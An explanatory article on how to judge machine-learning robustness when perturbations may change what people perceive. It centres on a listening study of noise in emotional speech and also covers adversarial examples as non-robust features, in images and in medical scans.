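# Human perception as the test of machine-learning robustness: perception-retaining and perception-altering perturbations

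## What a perturbation can do to an input and to its label

A robust machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs differ somewhat from the ones it learned from. Researchers usually test robustness by deliberately changing an input, such as by adding the sound of rain to a voice recording or swapping a synonym into a sentence, and checking whether the model's answer stays the same. This change is called a perturbation. The test is fair only if the correct answer also stays the same. In many tasks, the correct answer is whatever people perceive in the input, so researchers have to ask people what they perceive to know whether it has changed.

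Much of the vocabulary for this problem and most of the examples below come from speech emotion recognition, the task of identifying the emotion conveyed in a voice recording.

### Where labels come from

Models of this kind learn from items that already have a label, the answer the model should give. Supplying these labels is called annotation. For emotional speech, people listen to clips and rate them. According to *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026), version 2.0 of the widely used MSP-Podcast collection contains 267,905 podcast clips, each rated by at least five people.

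Raters pick an emotion from a list and also place the clip on numerical scales. Valence runs from negative to positive, and activation (sometimes called "arousal") from calm to excited. A shout of joy and a shout of rage both score high on activation but are at opposite ends of the valence scale. MSP-Podcast uses scales from 1 to 7, and *Describe Where You Are* (2024) uses the average of the raters' scores as the "ground truth", the answer a model has to match.

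IEMOCAP, an older collection, contains 10,039 utterances by ten actors. At least two people rated each utterance on scales from 1 to 5. Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2021), in *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation*, divided the average ratings into three labels: "low" up to 2.75, "mid" from there to 3.25, and "high" above that. If two raters score in whole points, "mid" means an average of exactly 3, and the label changes if one rater's score moves by a single point. A small change in what people hear can therefore make the old label wrong.

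### How a robustness test works

Perturbed inputs are useful for training as well as testing. Emotion datasets are small, so researchers augment them by adding altered copies of their clips, and each copy normally keeps the label of its original. A dataset might include a clip labeled "high activation" three times, once clean, once with wind noise and once with the sound of a creaking door, with the same label each time.

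For added noise, the usual measure of the dose is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise on a logarithmic scale:

SNR in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(speech power ÷ noise power)

At 20 decibels (dB), the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise. At 10 dB it has ten times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal.

Image researchers more often set a norm bound, a limit on the numerical size of the change. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the bound is 8 for each pixel, then a pixel at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. Other norm bounds limit the total change across the image.

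Within such a limit, a tester can perturb an input at random or search for the change that most harms the model's accuracy. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. For example, if a tester replaces "film" with "movie" in a glowing review and a sentiment classifier then labels the review negative, the altered review is an adversarial example.

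Robust accuracy is the share of test items that the model still labels correctly after perturbation. A model that gets 80 of 100 clean photographs right, and 55 right after somebody blurs them, has a robust accuracy of 55%. But "correctly" hides a choice. Write *x* for the original item and *x*′ for the perturbed one, *f* for the model's answer and *h* for the label people give. In the ordinary test, an item counts as correct when

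*f*(*x*′) = *h*(*x*)

Only the left side has a prime, which means the tester gives the model the altered input but checks its answer against the original input's label.

In *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers*, Mitra, Romana and colleagues at Apple (2025) mixed noise into MSP-Podcast test clips at 15 dB and 5 dB, then measured how well their models' scores agreed with listeners' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. For one of their stronger models, agreement on activation fell from 0.73 at 15 dB to 0.62 at the noisier 5 dB. The main text doesn't mention new listener ratings for the noisy clips. So the drop could be the model's failure, or part of it could be that people would rate the noisier clips differently, and we can't tell which from these two numbers. Model failure is the likelier explanation for plain background noise, but we can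 say so only because Jaiswal and Mower Provost ran a listening study and found that such noise seldom changed what people heard.

### Transcription and emotion

For some tasks, it is harmless to assume that a perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. In speech recognition, if a woman says "call me at nine" while a lorry goes past, the correct transcript is "call me at nine" even if the lorry drowns her out completely, because the transcript depends on what she said rather than on what listeners can hear. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), a dissertation, makes the same distinction between speaker identification, which has well-established "gold standard" labels, and emotion recognition, which lacks clear ones and often relies on perceptual ratings.

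Jaiswal and Mower Provost object that researchers carried the assumption over from speech recognition to emotion recognition without checking it. They acknowledge that adding lorry noise to a recording doesn't change what the speaker felt, but argue that it can still make the label wrong. In most emotion datasets, outside observers supply the labels, so a label records how the speaker came across, which can depend on whatever else is in the recording.

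What a speaker feels can be very different from what observers perceive. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) compares observers' labels with speakers' own ratings in MuSE, a collection of unacted monologues. Agreement was −0.039 for activation, which means no agreement, and 0.299 for valence. On the same kind of measure, agreement was much higher in IEMOCAP, where actors performed the emotions, at 0.561 for activation and 0.781 for valence, perhaps because actors try to make emotions clear to others.

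The reply does hold for some datasets, however. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) studied 6,902 clips of acted Italian speech. Each clip has two kinds of label: the emotion the speaker was told to act and the judgements of five listeners. The listeners' most common choice matched the instruction in 79.1% of clips, ranging from 92% for neutral speech to 67% for fear. Giordano and colleagues argue that neither label is the true one, because they record different things. If a researcher trains and tests on the acted emotion, added noise leaves the label unchanged, just as it would a transcript, because it can't change what the actor was told to do. If the label instead stands for what a listener would hear, noise may change it.

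### The four outcomes

Assuming the model got the original item right, a perturbation has four possible outcomes. It can change only the human label, only the model's answer, both, or neither.

| | Model's answer stays | Model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Human label stays** | Correct invariance | Excessive sensitivity (fault) |
| **Human label changes** | Excessive invariance (fault) | Correct change |

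Suppose a man says "they've offered me the job in Leeds" in an even voice. Listeners rate his speech in the middle of the valence scale, and so does the model.

Suppose we mix in steady rain at 10 dB and listeners still hear a man with no strong feelings about Leeds. If the model still answers "mid", it shows correct invariance. If it switches to "low", it shows excessive sensitivity, because the rain changed its answer without changing what listeners perceive. People usually mean this failure when they call a model brittle.

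We could instead add a short sob to the clip without the rain, as Jaiswal and Mower Provost did with some of their clips. A sob doesn't always change what people perceive, but when it does, perceived valence tends to go down. If listeners now rate the clip "low", a model that also moves to "low" has changed correctly, while one that stays at "mid" shows excessive invariance, because its output is the same as if the sob had been more rain.

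An ordinary robustness test marks the rain properly and gets the sob backwards. It compares both answers with the original label, "mid", so the model that followed the listeners fails and the one that ignored the sob passes. The repair is to put the prime on both sides:

*f*(*x*′) = *h*(*x*′)

This standard and the ordinary one always agree when the human label stays the same. They can disagree only when the human label changes (the bottom row of the table), because the ordinary test gives a model credit for wrongly keeping the original label.

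When a model changes its answer, the new answer also has to be right. If the model changes its answer to "high" in response to the sob but no listener does, the model is wrong under either standard.

### When people hear no clear label

The table applies only when people agree on an answer. If the rain is loud enough to drown out the voice, listeners may not have one. If the man's pitch is distorted, half of them might hear irritation and half amusement. In this fifth case there is no single *h*(*x*′) to compare with the model's answer, so neither keeping the old answer nor changing it is plainly correct.

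Labels are often unclear even before an input is perturbed. Of the 6,902 Italian clips that Giordano and colleagues studied, the five listeners agreed unanimously on 1,792 and tied on 715. MSP-Podcast labels a clip "No Agreement" when its raters don't converge. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (2025) reports 15,932 such clips in the training data for one competition and none in the test data, which excludes them by design.

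Leaving out unclear clips is reasonable for clean speech but riskier for perturbed speech. Suppose a distortion makes half of all clear clips unclear. If the tester drops every unclear clip before scoring, only the clips that the distortion didn't spoil remain, and the model looks fine.

Another option is to force a label, but the results are not encouraging. Giordano and colleagues needed one emotion per clip for part of their experiment, so they broke ties by choosing the tied emotion that came first in their list. Models trained on these labels matched them on 92% of the unanimous test clips and 48% of the ties. The tie-break must account for some of that gap, since a model can predict an emotion that just as many listeners chose and still be marked wrong.

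They also trained models on all the votes, so three votes for joy and two for surprise became a target of 0.6 and 0.4. These models picked the winning emotion about as well, but their probabilities were much closer to the listeners' split. The average mismatch fell from 1.223 to 0.510, where 0 is a perfect match. This suggests a more sensible requirement for the fifth case, that the model's confidence should spread out when the listeners' opinions do. The idea is still a proposal for perturbed speech, because the experiment used unperturbed clips and five votes only roughly indicate how a larger audience would divide.

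Jaiswal and Mower Provost used a blunter test, in which listeners compared each noisy clip with its original and said whether the emotion was the same or different. One attention check was a clip too noisy to understand, which a careful worker had to mark "different". That answer therefore covers both hearing another emotion and being unable to make anything out. Grouping the two is right for deciding whether the old label is still safe to use, but less helpful for deciding what the model should have answered.

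### Perception-retaining and perception-altering

A perturbation is perception-retaining if people still perceive the input's original label afterward, and perception-altering if it may change the label they perceive.

The idea predates the terms "perception-retaining" and "perception-altering". In a student workshop paper, *Noise-Based Augmentation Techniques for Emotion Datasets*, Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2020) criticized emotion models for performing poorly on noisy recordings even when the noise does not change how people perceive the emotion. They posted the first version of *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation* on 18 April 2021. It includes the listening study and the argument about labels, but describes the two kinds of noise in longer phrases. The paired terms first appear in the revision of 31 August 2023, and Jaiswal (2023) uses them again in her doctoral thesis at the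 University of Michigan, *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development*.

Jaiswal and Mower Provost hold that for perception-retaining noise, "the model should produce no change in predictions". They would keep perception-altering noise out of both training and evaluation for as long as only the old annotations are available. They wrote the definitions for noise in emotional speech, but the definitions don't depend on sound and apply equally well to a blurred photograph or a reworded sentence.

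The "may" in the second definition matters because Jaiswal and Mower Provost classified whole categories of noise rather than individual clips. They collected new ratings for noisy versions of 900 of the more than 10,000 utterances in IEMOCAP. For the rest, they knew which noise they had added but not how people would perceive the result. They therefore called a category perception-altering if it changed perception often enough to make the old labels unreliable. Most clips in such a category can still keep their labels, as the majority did even with added crying.

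## Why a model should ignore changes that people ignore

The rule that a model should keep its answer under perception-retaining noise sounds like common sense, but it depends on an argument that works for some tasks and fails for others. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The correct label for an input is the one people perceive in it.
2. The perturbation doesn't change what people perceive.
3. So the correct label is the same before and after the perturbation.
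4. The model gave the correct label for the original input.
5. So if the model gives a different answer for the perturbed input, that answer is wrong.

In symbols, step 2 is *h*(*x*′) = *h*(*x*) and step 4 is *f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*), so if *f*(*x*′) differs from *f*(*x*), it also differs from *h*(*x*′).

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 1, 2 or 4. Step 4 is easy to forget, but it matters when the model's original answer is wrong. If a model answers "low" for a clip that listeners rate "mid", and added rain changes its answer to "mid", the change is an improvement, even though it happened by chance. Step 2 is a factual claim that researchers can check by asking people, but no experiment on the model can settle step 1, because it is a claim about what the task is.

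### The engineering version

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned the same idea into a requirement that engineers can check before they put a vision system into a car. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the system's either. They objected that existing robustness tests mostly used changes almost too small to see. Drivers face frost, blur and changing light, which are easy to see, and still recognize the car in front. ResNet50, a common image classifier, failed to recognize the car in several altered photographs that gave people no trouble.

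Hu and colleagues define two versions of the requirement. "Correctness-preservation" requires the model to be at least as accurate on images altered within the range that people tolerate as it is on the originals. "Prediction-preservation" compares the model's predictions before and after the change, whether or not they are correct, so it doesn't require labels. The tolerated range for each kind of change comes from experiments with about 2,000 people.

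Correctness-preservation is more lenient than the five-step argument because it applies to a whole set of images. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 photographs correctly. After someone adds light frost, it gets six of those 90 wrong but correctly classifies six of the ten it had missed. Its accuracy is still 90%, so it passes, even though it makes six new errors by the standard of the five-step argument. Comparing its answers before and after the frost would show at least twelve changes, six of which are corrections.

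Hu and colleagues also give another reason for using people as the standard, which is that these systems take over tasks people normally do, so human performance is the least we should expect. A photograph of a car shows a car whether or not anyone recognizes it, so perception isn't what makes the label correct. But if a person can find the car through the frost, the image must still contain enough information to find it. This reasoning doesn't depend on step 1, so it can hold in tasks where step 1 is false.

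### Three kinds of task

The argument best fits the task of recognizing perceived emotion. The task is to judge how a voice comes across, so if listeners agree that it sounds calm, no other fact could prove them wrong. Step 1 is therefore true by definition, and the rest of the argument follows.

A medical diagnosis is different. A radiologist may look at a scan and judge a lump malignant, only for a biopsy to show that it is benign. The radiologist was estimating the answer, and the tissue sample overrules the estimate. This causes trouble for the argument in two ways:

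- Two patients' scans can look equally worrying to every radiologist while their biopsies give different results. A model that gives the two scans different answers could be right both times, but a rule that demands the same answer wherever experts see no difference would call one of them an error.
- Someone could blur a scan until radiologists change their answer from malignant to benign. The tumor is still there, so the model should still answer "malignant". A standard based on perception would mark it wrong for doing so.

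People can't even estimate some labels. A model can learn to predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors can't do reliably by looking. The correct answers come from the patients' records. If we literally required the same answer wherever people see no relevant difference, the model would have to give the same answer for every patient.

That model should still withstand a little camera noise, because noise doesn't change anyone's sex. But we know this from where the noise came from, without looking at the picture, just as we know that a passing lorry doesn't change what a speaker said. We also can't see whether the useful information is still there, since noise too faint for a doctor to notice might wipe out the pattern that the model relies on. In that case a wrong answer would still be wrong, but the most we could expect from the model is lower confidence.

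| Task | What makes a label correct | If people see or hear no difference | If people change their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived emotion | What listeners perceive | The correct label is the same | The correct label changes |
| Diagnosis checked by biopsy | The tissue sample | Two scans may still need different labels | The correct label may be the same |
| Sex from a retinal photograph | The patient's records | This tells us nothing about the label | People have no reliable answer to change |

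Labeling everyday photographs falls between labeling perceived emotion and making a diagnosis. Whether the camera was pointing at a dog is a fact about the world, but people get it right so often that their answer is a good substitute.

### What listeners hear and what speakers feel

The argument applies to emotion recognition only if the label represents what listeners perceive. Jaiswal measured how much listeners' perceptions differ from what speakers say they feel, using the unacted monologues of MuSE. Eight crowd workers rated the emotion in each clip, and she compared their average with the speaker's own rating. When workers heard the clips in random order, the gap in activation averaged 2.03 points for speakers under stress and 1.82 for the rest, about twice the activation ratings' standard deviation of 0.91. For valence, the gap was 1.20 points and the standard deviation 0.95.

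Workers who heard the clips of a monologue in their original order gave ratings a little closer to the speakers' own, with gaps of 1.96 and 1.67 for activation. What listeners perceive therefore depends partly on what they have just heard, so step 1 should also specify the listening conditions.

If an app is meant to track how a patient with depression feels, the correct label is the patient's actual feeling, and listeners' ratings only estimate it, like a radiologist's reading of a scan. A sob edited in afterward can't change that label, and listeners who hear no difference between two versions of a clip may be wrong about both. Developers can still sort noises by their effect on listeners to learn which ones leave enough information for a person to judge the clip, but not which ones change the label.

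### Signals that people can't see

Under this argument, a change that people can't perceive is unimportant. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) challenged this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by showing that an invisible change can alter evidence useful for getting the right answer.

They call any measurement that a model takes from an input a feature. Suppose the task is to tell dogs (*y* = +1) from cats (*y* = −1). A feature *g* is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

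average of *y* × *g*(*x*) > 0

A feature is robust if this average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most harmful change allowed to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an adversary can cancel or reverse it with a tiny change.

A made-up example shows why an accurate model would rely on such a feature. Suppose snout length averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint texture in the fur averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. If both measurements follow independent bell curves, snout length alone identifies 84% of the animals correctly and the texture alone identifies 98%. The most accurate rule weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives the snout a weight of 1 and the texture a weight of 40. A typical dog then scores

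1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5

and any positive score means "dog". Now someone lowers the texture by 0.2, too little for anyone to see. The score becomes

1 × 1 + 40 × (−0.1) = −3

and the model answers "cat". The rule is working as designed, because the texture really was the best evidence available. Ilyas and colleagues analyze a general version of this case and trace the weakness to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The change is small by the measure that limits the adversary but large compared with how much the texture normally varies.

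Their main experiment tested whether real models learn such features. They first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random, altered the pixels very slightly so that the classifier chose that class, and relabeled the photograph to match. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new model on these seemingly mislabeled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. The new model scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a model trained normally.

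They also ran a harder version in which each class always turned into one particular other class. If all the dogs became cats, a model that learned what the animals look like would call real dogs "cats" and score badly. The new model still got 43.7% right. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) later explained why they needed this version in a reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*. When the new classes were random, the tiny alterations might have added a faint visible trace of the new class, and a model could have learned from that. The fixed swap makes every visible feature lead to the wrong answer, so the model must have learned from the invisible signals.

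Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". People decided that the texture shouldn't count, and training a model only for accuracy doesn't make it ignore the texture.

This objection is weaker than it looks for labels defined by human perception. The texture predicts the label "dog" because, in ordinary photographs, it accompanies what people see. If somebody alters the texture but leaves the visible dog alone, the texture no longer matches what people see, and the correct label is still "dog". The model's answer is wrong, even if we can explain the error. Ilyas and colleagues make the same judgment when they describe their altered pictures as looking mislabeled to people. Their experiments do undermine the hope that these errors are glitches that would disappear as models got better at the original task. In the made-up example, ignoring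 the texture lowers a model's accuracy from about 99% to 84%.

The objection has more force in medicine, where an invisible signal might be real evidence of disease. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-class experiment on five collections of medical images. A model that learned only from the invisible signals scored 59.24% on tissue slides (11% by chance) and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays (50% by chance).

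Mouton and colleagues also trained models to resist adversarial changes, which discourages reliance on these signals. This training lowered accuracy on clean tissue slides from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on slides with blur, noise and other corruptions. They therefore think the choice of model should depend on where a hospital will use it. That seems right, though their images were only 32 pixels across and the exact trade-off may differ for full-size scans.

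Even if a model is highly accurate, the invisible signals it uses could come from the disease or from something that happens to accompany it, such as the settings of one hospital's scanner. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, asks whether we would use such features in our own judgments if we could recognize them. Radiologists would want to use an early sign of a tumor but ignore a trace of the scanner. The question is trivial for perceived emotion, because a cue that listeners could hear would already be part of what they perceive.

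### Are the signals real?

Some adversarial changes contain no useful signal. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that would fool one network but leave ten similar networks unaffected. These changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Changes found in the usual way fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time.

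Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with the fixed swap of classes. A model trained on the new kind of altered pictures got 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, while 75.9% of its answers matched the swapped labels. It had learned what the pictures visibly showed and attached the wrong names, as we would expect if the alterations held nothing useful. The objection doesn't apply to changes like these, which only exploit the quirks of a single network. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result but said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some would remain after the bugs were fixed.

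Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common each type is. They first repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments and got 62.0% with random classes and 33.4% with the fixed swap, which reproduced the original finding, although the second figure was about ten points lower than in the original. They then attacked one network and checked whether the attacks also affected four others, trained the same way from different random starting points. When each pixel could change by up to 3 brightness levels out of 255, about 40% of the successful attacks barely affected the other networks, which suggests they were bugs. At 8 levels, the share was only 0.2%. So a robustness test with a norm bound of 8, a common choice, mostly manipulates signals that several networks share, while a test with a smaller bound also includes many bugs specific to one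 network.

Researchers still disagree about how useful the shared signals are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that they are features. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), its argument is that the signals are shortcuts that help models trained on labeled examples but not models that learn in other ways. *Natural Jammers* adds that the signals can mislead models even on unaltered photographs, and identifies a set of ordinary test images on which robust models do better than standard ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives a more favorable account of the signals, arguing that some of them are entangled with patterns people can see and that they may be easier to interpret than they appear.

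Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue instead that a network confidently assigns vastly more inputs to a concept such as "cat" than people do. These inputs fill so much of the space of possible images that any photograph, including one of a dog, is close to some of them. If so, networks should be less robust when the region of inputs they assign to a concept has more dimensions, and this pattern held across 18 networks. On this account, the problem is less that people overlook good evidence than that models accept far too much as evidence. Both explanations could be true of the same network, and under either one "cat" is still the wrong answer for a picture in which everyone sees a dog.

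### What to do when perception changes

If a perturbation changes what people perceive, step 2 is false and the argument no longer implies that the model should keep its answer. The model could still keep it, change it to match the new perception, or abstain.

It makes sense for a model to keep its original answer when the label describes something the perturbation can't affect. For example, if a man calmly phones his bank while a child cries in the next room, listeners may rate the recording as sadder because of the crying. If the bank wants to know how the man feels, those listeners have made a mistake that a good model should avoid. The requirement that Hu and colleagues propose allows this because it applies only to changes within the range that people tolerate. A vision system that finds a car behind frost too thick for people to see through doesn't violate it.

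Jaiswal and Mower Provost suspect that emotion models sometimes learn to do something similar. If a noise is noticeable enough to change what people hear, it may also be distinctive enough for a model to separate from the voice and ignore. They see this as a danger because the noise does affect human listeners. It is a danger if the model is supposed to predict what listeners will hear, but it would be an advantage for the bank.

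If the label represents what listeners hear, the model's prediction should change when their perception changes. This follows from step 1, which also supported invariance. A film editor who adds laughter to a scene and wants to know how it will come across needs a model that responds to the laughter.

Finding *h*(*x*′) is difficult because people have to judge the perturbed inputs. Jaiswal and Mower Provost had three workers judge each of 9,000 noisy clips, which took 27,000 judgments. Judging ten noisy versions of every utterance in IEMOCAP the same way would take about 300,000. Without those judgments, a developer who wants the model to follow perception has to guess the new labels.

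Abstaining makes sense for a model when listeners have no clear answer or when noise has hidden the evidence. People can say when they can't make out a voice, and a model that can do the same is useful. Jaiswal and Mower Provost recommend running a second model alongside the emotion model to detect noise that would change a person's perception. A developer could use its warnings to decide when the emotion model should abstain.

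They also advise developers to remove the echo from echoing recordings or mark those recordings as low confidence. This is a little odd by their own standard, because they class echo as perception-retaining, so people can still get the correct answer from the recording and a good model should too. The advice makes more sense as a precaution for current models, which handle echo badly.

Abstaining on every difficult clip can also make a weak model look accurate, so a fair test has to report how often the model answered as well as how often it was right. If every listener hears a clip as sad after someone adds a sob, the clip has a clear answer, and a model that abstains has missed it.

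Jaiswal and Mower Provost avoided choosing among these options by excluding perception-altering noise from the analyses they relied on. They call gains and losses measured on such clips "unverified". Exclusion is the safest choice when only the old labels are available, since any score would be partly guesswork. But real recordings do contain laughter and crying, and a model that passes a test without those sounds could still fail on them in use.

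## The listening study that sorted noises in emotional speech

Jaiswal and Mower Provost checked step 2 of the argument for invariance, that the perturbation does not change perception, by paying crowd workers to compare clean clips of emotional speech with altered ones. They used the workers' answers to classify the noises as perception-retaining or perception-altering.

### The clips and the noises

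The study used 900 clips from IEMOCAP, 100 for each of the nine combinations of low, mid and high valence with low, mid and high activation. Rare combinations, such as calm contentment, therefore counted as much as common ones. The clips were split evenly between male and female speakers, and 30 of each 100 were unusually short or long.

They then altered every clip in ten ways, which made 9,000 noisy clips. Four of the ten alterations added background sounds chosen at random from ESC-50, a public collection. These included nature (rain, wind), non-speech human sounds (coughs, sneezes) and household sounds (creaking doors, ticking clocks). Each sound either began at the start of the clip and faded out or lasted for the whole clip, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20, 10 or 0 dB.

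The other six were random picks from a list of distortions:

- playing the whole clip at 1.25 or 0.75 times its normal speed
- speeding up one random part of it
- raising or lowering the pitch
- fading the volume in or out by 2% a second, as if the speaker were walking around
- adding the echo of a room
- inserting an "uh" or "umm" from the same speaker, with or without long pauses around it
- cutting out small words such as "the" and "so"
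- dropping letters the way casual speakers do, like the "g" in "going"
- adding a sob or a short laugh

It isn't clear how far the study shifted the pitch. The description gives three half octaves, which would raise a man's voice from 120 hertz to 339 hertz, about as high as a small child's. The results table lists factors of 1.25 and 0.75, which would shift the same voice to 150 and 90 hertz. The smaller change is much easier to believe, because most listeners still heard the same emotion afterward.

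### Same or different?

The listeners were 147 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All described themselves as native English speakers from the United States, and all had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 98%. Before starting, they read an explanation of valence and activation and had to pick which of two clips was higher on each.

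Workers compared each altered clip with its original. If they heard a difference in valence or activation, they had to rate the altered clip on both scales from 1 to 5, using rows of cartoon figures that represent the steps of each scale. Otherwise, they moved on to the next pair.

Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided whether the clip counted as "same" or "different". For example, if two workers thought a slowed-down clip sounded gloomier and the third heard no change, the clip counted as "different". The change rate for a noise is the share of its clips that counted as "different".

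Answering "same" took less work than answering "different" because it skipped the ratings. Jaiswal and Mower Provost therefore paid bonuses for time spent and excluded anyone who answered faster than the two clips could play. They also included two kinds of trick question: the incomprehensible clip, which a careful worker had to call "different", and a pair of unaltered clips. They excluded workers who reported a difference between the unaltered clips. In total, 8% of workers failed one of these checks.

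The incomprehensible clip catches workers who answer "same" to everything, but not those who answer "same" only when a difference is slight. The unaltered pair penalizes workers who report a difference that isn't there. Both checks push workers who are unsure toward "same", so the change rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

The study dismissed workers who answered "different" for unaltered pairs. It could instead have counted those answers as a baseline for the noises, because people don't answer perfectly consistently and will sometimes call two identical clips different. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether a change rate of 2% means that the noise changed people's perception of a few clips or had no effect.

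### How often each noise changed what people heard

Each noise has two change rates, one for valence and one for activation. The columns below aren't labeled valence or activation because the versions of the paper differ on which rate is which.

| Change to the clip | First rate | Second rate | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds of nature | 1–3% | 0–1% | Retaining |
| Human sounds other than speech | 1–4% | 0–1% | Retaining |
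| Household sounds | 2–5% | 0–1% | Retaining |
| One part sped up | 1% | 0% | Retaining |
| Small words or letters missing | 1% | 0% | Retaining |
| Volume fading in or out | 4% | 0–1% | Retaining |
| Room echo | 4% | 1% | Retaining |
| "Uh" or "umm" | 6% | 3% | Altering |
| "Uh" or "umm" with long pauses | 10% | 6% | Altering |
| Laugh | 16% | 17% | Altering |
| Sob | 20% | 22% | Altering |
| Whole clip faster | 13% | 3% | Altering |
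| Whole clip slower | 28% | 6% | Altering |
| Pitch raised | 22% | 7% | Altering |
| Pitch lowered | 29% | 10% | Altering |

Background sounds, even loud ones, hardly changed the emotion listeners perceived. Jaiswal and Mower Provost think listeners mentally filter them out, as people do when they follow a conversation on a busy street. Echo had little effect on listeners either, though it is among the noises that degrade models' performance most.

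Most listeners heard the same emotion in about four out of five clips that had a sob, so the sob had less effect than I would have expected.

 

The sobs came from AudioSet, a large collection of recorded sounds, and not from the speakers, so some workers may have heard them as a second person crying nearby.

The revised paper, however, lists "laughing or crying in the background" among the human sounds from ESC-50, which it treats as perception-retaining. A laugh therefore counts as retaining if it comes from ESC-50 and altering if it comes from the other collection. How loud or close the laugh sounds could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't give a reason. Someone who wants to add laughter to a dataset can't tell from the study which result to expect.

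Jaiswal and Mower Provost found no link between whether listeners' perception of a clip changed and the speaker's gender, the clip's length or its original emotion. This makes the category rates easier to apply to the rest of IEMOCAP, where the nine combinations aren't equally common. It also means that developers have no simple way to pick out the clips whose labels no longer fit.

The noises with the highest change rates are commonly used to augment training data. *EmoAugNet* (2025) trains an emotion recognizer with pitch shifting and both slow and fast time stretching, and IEMOCAP is one of its two datasets. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) audited several published recognizers and found altered copies in the test data as well, because the original researchers had augmented the whole dataset before splitting it. The paper mainly criticizes this practice because it lets a model memorize speakers,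 but some of the test clips may also have labels that no longer match the emotion listeners hear. How many depends on how strongly each team changed the pitch and speed.

### Valence or activation?

The first version of the paper, from April 2021, gives the activation rate first for every perception-altering noise. The table in the revised version has the same numbers in the same order but labels the first column valence. The revised text then follows the old labels for some noises and the new ones for others. The share of clips whose *activation* changed is therefore:

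| Change to the clip | 2021 version | Revised table | Revised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laugh | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| Sob | 20% | 22% | 22% |
| Whole clip faster | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| Whole clip slower | 28% | 6% | 6% |
| Pitch raised | 22% | 7% | 22% |
| Pitch lowered | 29% | 10% | 10% |

The mix-up is harmless for laughs and sobs, but it reverses the finding for speed and pitch. Jaiswal's thesis repeats the revised table and text, so it doesn't help resolve the mix-up.

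The 2021 labels are probably correct, because speed and pitch are obvious signs of how excited someone is, while valence is hard to convey through sound alone. According to the revised text, raising the pitch mostly changes activation but lowering it mostly changes valence, which would be strange. This is still a guess based on how the numbers should look, and only the workers' original answers could confirm it.

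The versions also differ on the direction of some changes. In the 2021 version, a sob and faster speech both made people sound more excited (higher activation), but in the revised table both lower activation on average, the sob by 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1.

A similar confusion affects how well the workers agreed. The 2021 version says that they "agreed in 79% of the cases". The revised version gives 79% for activation and 76% for valence, but calls these figures Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

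kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

These claims are very different when nearly everyone answers "same". If the noises came up equally often, the average change rate in the study was about 7%. Two workers who each answered "different" at random 7% of the time would agree on 87% of pairs (0.93² + 0.07²). A kappa of 0.79 would require them to agree on about 97%.

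Suppose instead that 79% is the share of pairs on which all three workers gave the same answer, so that they split on the other 21%. A majority answered "different" on only about 7% of pairs, so on at least 14%, one worker heard a change and was outvoted. That is at least twice the number of recorded changes, so a noise with a low change rate could still alter what a fair number of people hear. If the kappa is right and describes the same-or-different answers, few workers were outvoted this way.

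### Where to draw the line

Jaiswal and Mower Provost don't give a cut-off for calling a noise perception-altering. Going by the table, it must lie between 5% (household sounds at the start of a clip) and 6% (a short "uh" or "umm").

The gap between 5% and 6% is tiny. If the random picks came out even, each setting of a background sound was applied to about 300 clips and each kind of filler to about 270, so the 5% is 15 clips and the 6% is 16. With samples of this size, chance could easily move either rate by two or three percentage points, and a repeat of the study might well reverse the order of these two noises. Pitch changes and slower speech are far enough above the line that this wouldn't happen to them.

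The split between the categories is also less clean than their names suggest. Lowering the pitch changed the perceived emotion most often, but it still left the emotion unchanged in 71% of clips. If a developer lowered the pitch of 1,000 clips, about 290 labels would no longer match the emotion listeners hear, but discarding the whole set would also lose about 710 good labels. With household sounds at their worst, about 50 labels in 1,000 would be wrong, and keeping the whole set would leave those in the data.

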